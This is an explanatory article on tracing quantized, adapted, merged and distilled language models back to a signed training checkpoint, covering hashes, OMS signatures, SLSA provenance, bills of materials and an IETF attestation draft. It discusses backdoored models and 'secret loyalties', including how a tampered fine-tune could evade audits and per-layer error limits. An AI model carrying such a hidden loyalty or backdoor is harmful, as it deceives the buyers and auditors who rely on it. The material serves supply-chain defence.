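# Tracing quantized, adapted, merged and distilled AI models back to an attested checkpoint

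## How a hash ties a deployed model to its training run

An AI language model is stored as a set of files, made up almost entirely of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. One company may train a model, another may host its files and a third may run them. Model provenance is the study of how to show that the deployed files came from a particular training run. In its basic method, weight binding, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the finished weights and signs it, and whoever runs the model later computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. This works for exact copies, but many of the models in use are altered copies, which are harder to trace.

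### Hashes, manifests, signatures and Merkle roots

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number computed from a file of any size with a public formula. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, which programs display as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so 64 characters can identify a file of many gigabytes.

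A model usually comes as a folder containing weights split over several files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. A manifest lists every file in the folder with its hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest instead of each file, because with separate signatures a user would have to fetch and check every one, and the signed files could get out of sync. Hashing the manifest gives a single root hash for the whole model.

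A hash alone offers little protection against an attacker who can replace the file on a website, because that attacker can often replace the hash printed beside it too. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash shows that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded them, but not whether they were ever the right bytes. A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the manifest to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest.

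For training data, which may include millions of documents, developers can use a Merkle tree. With four documents, the developer hashes each one to get h1 to h4, then hashes h1 and h2 together to get a, h3 and h4 together to get b, and a and b together to get the Merkle root. Changing any document changes the root. To prove that document 3 was in the set, the developer hands over the document, h4 and a. The checker computes h3, then b, then the root, without seeing the other three documents. The number of hashes in such a proof grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, so a proof for 15 million documents contains at most 24.

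### One model from training data to deployment

Suppose a company, Northlake, trains Heron, a model with 70 billion weights, and sells it to a government agency that will run it on its own servers. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of signed records for such a model. It is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no official standing. Heron's chain follows the draft but adds a separate record for the training run.

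Before training starts, Northlake hashes every document in the corpus, builds the Merkle tree, and signs the root along with the date and the number of documents. It posts the signed root to a public append-only log so that it cannot quietly substitute another corpus later. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and halts if the result differs from the signed root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) implements this check for a dataset of audio recordings, where changing a single label stops the run.

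Northlake's training system then writes the run record, which contains the data root, the hash of the training code, the settings and a run identifier. When training ends, the system hashes the final checkpoint's files into a manifest, enters the manifest's root hash in the run record as the output, and signs both the manifest and the record. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, in which a named party attests only to a model with a certain hash, from a provenance claim, which also covers the process and inputs that produced the model. Heron's run record is a provenance claim.

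Finally, the agency downloads Heron, which is about 140 gigabytes. Its software checks Northlake's signature on the manifest, hashes each downloaded file and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the model fails. The software then follows the references back from the manifest to the run record and from there to the data root, checking a signature at each step. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds under 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%.

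### What a match shows

If every comparison succeeds, the agency knows its files are bit for bit identical to the ones Northlake signed. The check would have failed if the download had been corrupted or a model hub had swapped the weights.

The step from those files back to the training run is weaker, because it rests on Northlake's word. The hashes don't stop Northlake from training on one corpus and signing the root of another. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to replace the developer's word with a proof. In some, the developer gives a checker a transcript of the training and the entire dataset, which few companies would agree to. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data private but require very large proofs or very long computing times. The review found none that scaled to large models. A later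 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still describes proofs of training as being at the stage of definitions and prototypes. For now, a buyer has a signed claim and knows who is responsible if it turns out to be false.

An accurate record can also describe a bad training run. A Merkle root commits Northlake to a set of documents but doesn't show that any of them is trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, in models of up to 13 billion weights. A corpus of 15 million documents would still have a valid root if it included 250 such documents.

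The chain also does not help if an attacker controls the machine that signs. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, carried none. The attestations did not stop the first releases, but they let investigators tell the two batches apart afterward. Google attached the same condition to its account of model signing, saying that the guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

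A smaller gap is that the software verifies the files once, usually when it loads the model. Kliukovkin points out that another program with access to the same storage could alter them between the check and their use.

### The OpenSSF format and NVIDIA's catalogue

The nearest real counterpart to Heron's manifest is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released the software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). They wanted developers to sign models during training, and users to verify them whenever they are uploaded to a model hub, deployed, or used as the starting point for another model.

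In June 2025 the group formalised the file format as OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that contains a list of all the model's files with a hash for each, optional notes, and a signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. A developer can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the service records the signing in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is meant to prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name unnoticed.

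An OMS signature covers the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and any other files the developer put in the folder. It does not cover the training data or the training run. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, they listed training data sources and hardware among the things they hoped to add. OMS supplies the manifest and the comparison at deployment in Heron's chain, but it has no standard equivalent for the two earlier records.

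NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and the signature would then cover the tampered version. NVIDIA's illustration of the "signed" badge shows a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A user can verify that NVIDIA published these files, but has to trust NVIDIA's handling of them for the link to Meta's training run.

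Adoption beyond NVIDIA is patchy. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it posts on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, though its verification instructions call the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports a trial in which Google's hub Kaggle automatically signed models as their makers uploaded them. Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share of Hugging Face models with an older kind of signature, on individual uploads, below 2%. That figure comes from studies in 2023 and 2024, before OMS. Verification lags behind signing. In July 2026 Kliukovkin found that publishers do sign models, but that checking signatures on the serving side was still manual. His proposal to build these checks into KServe, a widely used system for running models, was still under review.

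### Checking a model on someone else's computer

All of this assumes that the agency holds the files. If Northlake runs Heron and the agency only sends it questions, the agency can't hash the files itself, and as Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes, a provider could show auditors one model and deploy another. Remote attestation addresses this case. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. As the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved program. If that program hashes the weights before loading them and includes the result in the signed statement, the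 user also learns which weights it loaded. Companies have begun to use the same evidence to control access to weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a scheme in which a customer's machine can use a provider's confidential weights only if its measurements satisfy the provider's policy. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and did not run on real chips.

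### Why a government buyer would want the chain

A secret loyalty is a model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call that person or group the principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Their definition requires that someone caused the disposition deliberately and that the people who operate, audit or use the model do not know of it. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for a model that works toward its principal's goals across many situations without needing a trigger phrase, whereas Kwon and colleagues also include models that act only on a narrow trigger.

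Governments are an attractive target. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They describe how a compromised model could underrate an adversary's forces in intelligence work or insert small flaws into government software. Testing is an unreliable defence. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with secret loyalties that auditors could miss when they saw only the models' answers.

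Unlike a test, the chain lets the agency apply whatever auditors learned about the signed checkpoint to the copy on its own servers. It also rules out tampering by anyone who gained access to the files only after the signing. If a secret loyalty were discovered later, investigators could use the run record to identify which data and code to search. The chain offers the least protection against people who control the signing. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts company leaders and state actors at the top of its list of suspects, because senior staff have direct access to the training systems and can get around security rules. Such an executive could insert a loyalty before Northlake signs anything, and every later comparison would still succeed.

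### Four changes that break the match

Suppose the agency wants to run Heron on ordinary workstations, which cannot hold 140 gigabytes in memory. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, and loses some accuracy. It changes nearly every number in the weight files, so every hash of those files changes too.

The agency might also use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter to make Heron follow its house style. The adapter is a small file of weight changes that the software adds to the unchanged base model. Heron's own files still match the manifest, but the manifest doesn't list the adapter, and the model that answers questions is the sum of the two. If an engineer permanently merges the changes into the weights, the base files no longer match either.

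Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without further training. The simplest version averages them. If someone merges Heron with another company's model, the result has two parents. Each parent may have a valid signature, but the merged model's files match neither parent's.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model may be a tenth of Heron's size and may never have contained any of Heron's weights, so nothing in its files can be compared with Heron's manifest, even approximately.

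A hash check fails in the same way whether a saboteur altered one weight or an honest engineer rounded all 70 billion. CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the new version. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this is not enough on its own, because the new signature shows who made the quantized file, and someone who planted a backdoor while quantizing could sign it just as validly. They add that the person who quantizes a model is usually not the one who signed the original, so no signature connects the two files.

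## Two proposals for recording where a changed model came from

Suppose a small company, Millbrook, quantizes Heron to about 4 bits per weight and publishes the result in GGUF, the format that the programs llama.cpp and Ollama use for quantized models. The file is about 43 gigabytes, small enough for the agency's workstations. Millbrook signs it, but the agency still needs a way to connect that signature to Northlake's.

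Developers have proposed two rather different designs for a connecting record. One is in issue 588 on the GitHub page of model-transparency, the Sigstore project that maintains the software for OMS signatures. The other is the Internet-Draft by Sharif that supplied most of Heron's chain of records.

### Issue 588: independent signatures and a list of ancestors

The issue begins by listing ways to make one model, the child, from one or more parents, including quantization, merging, distillation, and compression by removing weights or layers. The question is what should happen to the parent's security records when someone makes a child model.

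In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a related issue on the same page, ralphbean lists several kinds of record: the OMS signature; SLSA provenance, which describes how someone built the model; and a bill of materials, which lists what went into it. All of them can use the same envelope, an in-toto statement, which is a format for signed claims about software. The statement's subject is the hash of a file, and its predicate is the claim about that file.

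Under the proposal, the child's signature should be completely independent of the parent's, because the child consists entirely of new files and Northlake never saw the bytes in Millbrook's. Packaging Northlake's signature with Millbrook's file could mislead a hurried user into thinking Northlake had approved the quantized version. Independent signatures also let the agency verify Millbrook's file without downloading the 140-gigabyte original, and keep doing so if Northlake withdraws Heron.

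The proposal records a model's lineage in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An SBOM lets a company quickly check whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were designed for ordinary software, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that such standards could not meaningfully capture datasets, trained models or fine-tuned checkpoints. Both formats now have sections for AI, and the result is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

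Both also have fields for ancestry. In CycloneDX, a component can have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. Each ancestor is a full entry with its own name, version and hashes, and can have its own pedigree. In SPDX, the writer states a relationship between two entries, such as "descendant of", and can mark whether the list of relationships is complete. Millbrook's bill would list the GGUF file and, as its ancestor, Heron with the hash from Northlake's manifest. The agency could then use that hash to find Northlake's manifest and check its signature.

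In practice, there is usually an intermediate file. The GGUF publishers whom Liu and Tsai studied first convert the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file and then quantize that. Northlake never signed the 16-bit file, so Northlake's records don't include its hash. A complete bill would list the 16-bit file as the parent and Heron as the grandparent. If Millbrook lists only the 16-bit file, the agency's search stops there and doesn't reach Northlake.

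### Should SLSA provenance list the parent?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework for recording how someone built software. A SLSA provenance record identifies the system that ran the build, the instructions it received, the inputs it fetched and the hash of the output. From level 2 upwards, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, and at level 3 the customer who started the job can't access the signing key. If Millbrook quantizes Heron on such a service, the agency has a record signed by the service, not by Millbrook.

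Under the proposal in issue 588, the child's provenance describes only the job that made the child, because SLSA is not transitive. A build's level does not depend on the levels of its inputs, so Millbrook's quantization job could reach level 3 even if Northlake had trained Heron on machines that half the company could log in to. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise Millbrook could not earn a level until Northlake had, Northlake would have to wait for the makers of its training software, and nobody could get started. The buyer therefore has to collect the records for each stage and judge them separately.

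The rival proposal is to list the parent as a dependency in the child's provenance. The release candidate for SLSA 1.0 defined dependencies as all the artifacts that a build fetches while it starts up or runs. Its example is a build whose instructions contain the address of a code repository; the provenance can then record the exact version that the build system found there. By the same logic, Millbrook's instructions would contain Heron's address on a model hub, and the provenance would record the hash of what the service downloaded. Google (2023) also regarded training as a kind of build, though its engineers thought SLSA needed more work before it could describe datasets and pretrained models as dependencies. In issue 978 on SLSA's own tracker, a contributor asked whether provenance should contain everything in the bill of materials plus the details of the build system, whether provenance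 and the bill of materials should never overlap, or whether each implementer decides.

For a quantized model, listing the parent seems clearly better, because the build service then records the download independently. Without that entry, the only statement that Millbrook started from Heron is in a bill that Millbrook wrote. Listing the parent doesn't make SLSA transitive, since the agency would learn only which files went into the job and would still have to look up Northlake's records to learn anything about them.

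The entry is limited evidence, though. SLSA treats the completeness of the dependency list as best effort, so the job may have used a second model that isn't listed. A job can also download Heron, ignore it and write out something else. The agency would have to read the recorded instructions as well. They are fairly reassuring if they run an unmodified release of llama.cpp's quantizer on the downloaded files, but not if they run a private script.

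SLSA also has a way to record checks on the parent. Its *Dependency Provenance* describes a statement that a company's download platform issues whenever it admits an outside component. The statement records where the component came from and whether its hash and the publisher's signature passed verification. At higher levels it also records the result of checking the component's own provenance. If Millbrook brought Heron in through such a platform, the agency could see a record that the platform had checked Northlake's signature at the time, but it would have to trust Millbrook's platform to have done so properly.

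Keeping all these statements separate makes it easy to add or remove one. A company's registry can sign the file again on arrival, and its test team can attach results, without changing what Millbrook signed. But if someone deletes the bill of materials from the package, the signature on the weights still verifies and the agency's software reports no error. The agency will notice only if its own policy is to reject models without a bill.

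### How reliable are declared ancestors?

An ancestor field contains whatever the writer puts in it. The best evidence on how well people fill in such information comes from a 2026 paper. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* inferred missing details about models from the models themselves and compared the results with what uploaders had declared. Of 155 patterns of descent between models, 86 were missing from the declared information. Filling in the gaps raised the share of patterns with incompatible licences from 34.8% to 36.8%.

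These were voluntary entries on a model hub, and a company that sells to governments would presumably take more care. Still, given these figures, an empty ancestor field can't be taken to mean that a model has no parent. The researchers found that reuse often alternates between fine-tuning, which splits a family into branches, and merging, which joins branches again. They concluded that future AIBOM standards need to handle family trees that loop back on themselves.

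Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* describes a project based on the observation that people can reliably capture a model's lineage, build settings and any modifications made during training only at training or build time. Afterwards the information may no longer exist. Red Hat's researchers also plan to work on validating the parents that people claim for fine-tuned models, which would address the bigger weakness.

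Sharif objects in his draft that SPDX and CycloneDX describe lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification. This is only partly fair to the proposal in issue 588, because Millbrook can sign its bill as an in-toto statement, and the hash in the ancestor entry lets the agency identify exactly one version of Heron. But the signature proves only that Millbrook made the claim. CoSAI includes this limit in its wording, where each claim holds "as attested by identity A". A buyer can then set a policy about whose claims to accept. The agency might accept only Northlake's claims about Heron's children, which would exclude most quantized models on public hubs.

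### Sharif's chain

Sharif published version 00 of his draft on 31 March 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless the author posts a new version, and this one was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a version 01, dated 26 August 2026, which expires in late February 2027. Sharif did not need anyone's approval to renew the draft. The details below come from the March version.

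Sharif's chain has five kinds of signed record, one each for the training data, the weights, an optional quantization, the deployment, and every answer the deployed model gives. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can replace the parent's record without breaking the child's. This is the main difference from issue 588, where the child's signature stands alone and its connection to the parent is an entry in a list.

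Millbrook would fill in the quantization record like this:

- The type and version fields mark it as a quantization record in version 1.0 of the format.
- The source model ID is Heron's name.
- The source weight hash and source weight signature are copies of the hash and signature that Northlake produced for the full-precision weights.
- The weight attestation hash is the hash of Northlake's whole weight record, and it forms the link to the parent.
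- The quantization method is a label such as "gguf-q4_k_m", a common 4-bit recipe.
- The quantized hash is the SHA-256 hash of Millbrook's finished file.
- The tool field gives the release of llama.cpp that Millbrook used, and the tool hash identifies the exact program.
- The layer manifest has an entry for every layer, with a hash of the original layer, a hash of the quantized one and two measures of the rounding error.
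- The record ends with a timestamp, the name of the issuer and Millbrook's signature.

The source weight hash covers less than an OMS signature does. Sharif computes it from the weights alone, in a "canonical order" that he doesn't define, and leaves out the tokenizer and the chat template, the text pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input. A GGUF file contains both, so Millbrook's hash of the finished file covers them. But Northlake's weight record doesn't cover either, so Millbrook could alter the template without contradicting any link in the chain.

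None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined, including this one, requires all the inputs an outsider would need to repeat the quantization and compare the result.

### The per-layer error limits

The layer manifest is the most original part of the record because it records how far the child has moved from its parent. The first figure is the maximum absolute error, the largest gap between any original weight and its rounded value. The second is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps. For example, if quantization changed a layer's three weights from 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 to 0.48, −0.24 and 0.12, the gaps would be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so the maximum absolute error would be 0.04 and the mean squared error 0.0008.

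Sharif suggests that unusually high errors in some layers may point to tampering during quantization. He writes that implementers "should" set a maximum error for each method and reject models that exceed it. In internet standards, "should" is weaker than "must", and the draft contains no suggested values.

It does contain a sample entry, with a maximum absolute error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, which here is 0.00000144. The sample's mean squared error is about twenty times that. The entry is only an example, but it illustrates that the signer can enter any number in these fields and the signature will still be valid.

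The agency can do better by measuring the errors itself. It needs both Heron and Millbrook's file, about 183 gigabytes in total, but it can compare them one layer at a time on the same workstation without running either model. If Millbrook's file came from an unrelated model, the agency would see at once that the two sets of weights bore no relation to each other.

Small changes can barely affect these error measures. Take a layer of 16 million weights whose rounded values are evenly spaced, a step of *s* apart. Errors from honest rounding are spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, so the mean squared error is *s*²/12. If Millbrook moves 1,000 chosen weights by one extra step, each adds about *s*² to the total squared error, which raises the mean by less than 0.1%. The maximum error may not change either, because real GGUF files use a different step for each small block of weights, and the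 widest step determines the layer's maximum. In a block with steps half as wide, Millbrook can move a weight to the rounded value on its other side and stay under that maximum.

A light fine-tune before quantization would also be hard to detect. If it typically shifted weights by a tenth of a quantization step, the mean squared error would rise by about 12%. That increase could easily fall within a limit loose enough to allow for different quantization recipes. Liu and Tsai make the same criticism of the draft's limits. In their tests, a targeted edit that stayed below a similar threshold changed which word a small model produced next.

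### Tracing one answer back to the training data

Suppose Millbrook also hosts its quantized Heron as a service. The agency sends it a question and wants to trace the answer back to the attested checkpoint.

The answer arrives with headers, short labelled fields that accompany a web response. They include a signature, a key ID, the model's name and weight hash, a timestamp, a sequence number and a nonce, which is a random value that should never occur twice. The agency's software downloads Millbrook's list of public keys from a fixed web address and finds the one with the matching ID. It hashes the answer, reassembles the exact data that Millbrook's server signed, and checks the signature. It rejects the answer if the timestamp is more than 300 seconds off or if it has seen the nonce before. In the March version, the signed data also includes the model version and a deployment ID, but neither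 is in the headers, so the software has to get them somewhere else, perhaps from the key list.

The agency next fetches the deployment record, checks its signature, and confirms that its weight hash matches the one in the answer. The draft's procedure then goes to the weight record, but a quantized model's deployment record can point to a quantization record instead, as it does here. The agency therefore has to add a step in which it checks Millbrook's signature on the quantization record, confirms that the quantized hash matches the weight hash in the deployment record, and follows the link to Northlake's weight record.

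The procedure checks that each link leads to the right record, but after the deployment record it does not check that the weight hashes inside the records agree. A dishonest host could write a deployment record that contained another model's hash and a link to Northlake's genuine record for Heron, and every step that Sharif lists would succeed. The procedure should also compare the hashes at each stage, which would catch the mismatch and take almost no extra computation.

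The agency then verifies Northlake's signature on the weight record and follows the last link to the training data record. That record contains the Merkle root, the document and token counts, a licence statement, and a note on how Northlake screened the data for malicious documents and how many it flagged.

The whole trace takes five signature checks and a few small downloads, far less work than measuring the errors. It shows the agency that two companies have made a consistent set of claims, but not that Millbrook's server used the weights in the record, because the server could run a cheaper model and sign the answers with the same key. The deployment record has a field for hardware evidence of which weights the server used, but the verification procedure has no step for checking that evidence.

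The keys are a further difficulty for Millbrook. Sharif describes a hierarchy with one provider at the top, whose root key signs the keys for model records. Those keys are separate from the short-lived keys for answers. He warns that anyone who steals the root key can forge the entire chain, and recommends keeping it in secure hardware. But the hierarchy doesn't include an outside company that quantizes someone else's model. The agency would have to trust Northlake's root key for one end of the chain and Millbrook's for the other, and decide for itself whether Millbrook was entitled to make a version of Heron.

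### What the agency can check about Millbrook's file

The table applies both designs to the same 43-gigabyte file. It assumes that Millbrook fills in every field, including the optional ones.

| Question | Records under issue 588 | Records under Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file Millbrook released? | The agency can check the signature and hashes. | The agency can check the signed hash of the file. |
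| Which model does Millbrook claim as the parent? | The ancestor entry contains a hash, which the agency can match to Northlake's manifest. | The record contains a link to Northlake's signed weight record. |
| Did the file really come from that model? | Millbrook's word, plus the build service's if its provenance lists Heron. | Millbrook's word, unless the agency measures the errors, which exposes only large differences. |
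| What data did Northlake train on? | Northlake's bill of materials may list it. | The chain leads to Northlake's signed Merkle root. |
| Which model answered a question? | No record. | A signed answer, which is Millbrook's word without hardware evidence. |

The third question matters most for a secret loyalty. Suppose Millbrook fine-tunes Heron to favour a foreign supplier, quantizes the altered version, and puts the original Heron's hash in its records. Northlake's hash and signature are public, so Millbrook can easily copy them. Under issue 588, every signature would verify and the ancestor entry would lead to a genuine manifest. Under Sharif's draft, the links would also hold, and Millbrook could make up plausible error figures or perhaps even pass an honest measurement. Only a build service's independent record would make the lie harder, because Millbrook would have to get its alterations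 into a job whose inputs and instructions the agency can read.

So a government buyer would benefit from asking for SLSA provenance that lists the parent model, whichever design it prefers for the rest. It can also ask for Sharif's link to the weight record. The main drawback is that Millbrook has to quantize on a hosted service that can handle a 140-gigabyte model. A volunteer who quantizes models on a home computer has no such service and can offer only a signature.

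The designs differ more for other kinds of change. A CycloneDX pedigree can list several ancestors, so it can represent a merged model. Each of Sharif's records refers to a single predecessor, and the draft has no record type for fine-tuning, adapters, merging or distillation.

### C2PA credentials for models

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed credentials that show how someone made or edited a photograph. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these credentials to datasets and models, and includes a section on fine-tuning. The credentials can go in a separate file beside the data.

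A C2PA credential can list "ingredients", the earlier works that went into the new one. A fine-tuned Heron's credential could list Heron and the new training data. When an ingredient already has a credential, the software copies that credential into the new one and records whether it passed validation at the time. This is closer to Sharif's chain than to issue 588, because the child carries its parent's signed record. The agency could check Northlake's signature on the copied credential without contacting Northlake. It would still need Heron's files to confirm that the credential matches the real Heron, and it would have to rely on whoever signed the child's credential to learn whether the fine-tuning really began from those files.

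### What official guidance asks for

Governments have so far concentrated on bills of materials. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in 2023 that AI models and their dependencies, including data, belong in a software bill of materials because AI is software. The paper traces the idea through a 2025 statement by the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies to their May 2026 guidelines.

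The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) drew up those guidelines between August 2025 and February 2026. They list minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, in addition to those that apply to any software. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* gives the additions as model identity, dataset properties, infrastructure dependencies, security measures and information about the system. Millbrook's file would need its own entry as a model, but none of those headings is specific to changes made to a model after training. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as the technology does, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). CISA and its partner agencies have already updated the general elements, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026.

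Industry advice is a little more specific about changes. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software industry group SAFECode, includes the lineage of datasets in an AI bill of materials and recommends generating a new bill at several points in a model's life. Millbrook's quantization would be an obvious time to generate one.

All of this is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the G7 guidance with the parallel duties in the EU AI Act, which are binding once they take effect. The Act comes closest to an official request for records on changed models. Under recital 109, a company that modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model should document the modification, for example by adding the changes and any new training data to the existing technical documentation. But in guidelines from July 2025,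 the European Commission applied those duties only where the modification used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantization involves no training, so Millbrook would have no duty under the guidelines to record anything about Heron.

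## Rebuilding quantized GGUF files to check them

Neither design lets the agency confirm for itself that Millbrook's file came from Heron. To do that, the agency can repeat the quantization and check whether it gets an identical file, a method called re-derivation. If the files match, the agency doesn't have to trust Millbrook. But the agency has to copy Millbrook's procedure exactly, including how the software was compiled, and publishers rarely record that much detail.

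GGUF files are a good place to start because many people run them. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) reports that llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, and that Hugging Face's transformers library now runs GGUF files too. llama.cpp also quantizes on a CPU, so the agency doesn't need a GPU to repeat the work.

### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code. The software picks a scale for each group of weights, divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. It stores the codes and the scales and discards the original weights. To run the model, the software multiplies each code by its group's scale to approximate the original weight.

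For example, dividing four Heron weights, 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.48, by a scale of 0.1 gives 3.1, −1.2, 0.7 and 4.8, which round to the codes 3, −1, 1 and 5. Another model with weights of 0.27, −0.14, 0.12 and 0.53 in the same places would give 2.7, −1.4, 1.2 and 5.3, which round to the same four codes.

| Heron's weight | Other model's weight | Code for both | Weight after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
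| 0.31 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −0.12 | −0.14 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.48 | 0.53 | 5 | 0.5 |

Like any edit, rounding changes the hash, and it can also turn two different parent models into the same quantized model. At this scale, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes the code 3, and the standard 16-bit number format has about 410 values in that range. More than 300 billion different sets of four weights produce the codes 3, −1, 1 and 5.

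All of those parents are close to one another, since two weights with the same code are at most one step apart. An unrelated model would have no realistic chance of producing Heron's codes across 70 billion weights. But a rebuild can't prove which parent Millbrook used. If Millbrook had started from a slightly altered Heron and rounding had removed every alteration, its file would be identical to one made from Heron itself, so the agency would have no reason to worry.

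Real GGUF files are more elaborate. In the common formats, known as k-quants, the software handles weights in groups of 256, splits each group into smaller blocks with their own scales, and searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error in each block. For Heron's four weights, changing the scale from 0.1 to about 0.0978 while keeping the same codes lowers the total squared error from 0.0018 to 0.0016.

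A calibration file, or imatrix, also changes the result. To make one, the publisher runs the model on a sample text and records which weights matter most. The search then counts errors on those weights more heavily. If the third weight in the example, 0.07, counted ten times as much as the others, the best scale for the same codes would fall to about 0.0922.

### From signatures to reproducible builds

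Millbrook's signature covers only its own file, and anything Millbrook signs about Heron is still an unverified claim. As Liu and Tsai argue, someone has to recompute the quantized file from the signed weights and compare the hashes to bind the two. A signed statement is valuable if it gives a third party enough detail to do that.

Software distributors faced the same problem earlier. Anyone can read a program's source code, but users run the compiled version, and a signature on that version doesn't show that it came from the source. Developers solve this with reproducible builds, in which compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes, so an outsider can compile the source and compare the result with the distributed version. Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests in which over 96% of the packages in a release of Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt under deliberately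 varied conditions.

Much of the remaining variation in software builds comes from details such as timestamps and folder names, which developers can strip out. They either keep the rest of the environment from affecting the output or record it. Debian, for example, publishes files that describe the machine and tools used to build each package.

llama.cpp's developers have already done some of this for the program itself. bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, explains that compiling llama.cpp on different machines used to produce different programs, which made it hard to verify results. The project merged a change to prevent this in January 2025. It helps the agency confirm that Millbrook's copy of the quantizer matches the public source code, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantizer writes the same model file on every machine.

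### What goes into a quantized file

Liu and Tsai write quantization as a function, Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where Q is the finished file. The agency needs all five inputs:

- W is the full-precision weights. For most GGUF files this means the intermediate 16-bit version.
- θ is the recipe, which gives the format of every tensor. A tensor is one array of weights, and a layer contains several.
- C is the calibration file, if the publisher used one.
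- M is everything in the file besides the weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template.
- E is the environment: the release of the quantizer, the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

Files with the same label can be made with different recipes. "Q4_K_M" is a preset that mixes several formats, mostly 4-bit, and a publisher can override it tensor by tensor. Debian's *LLAMA-QUANTIZE(1)*, the manual page for llama.cpp's quantizer, lists options for choosing the format of particular tensors, applying the calibration file to only some tensors, and removing layers. Publishers compete on these choices. Unsloth credits much of the quality of its latest GGUF files to better layer selection and a better calibration dataset. It publishes the resulting calibration file, which removes one obstacle to a rebuild.

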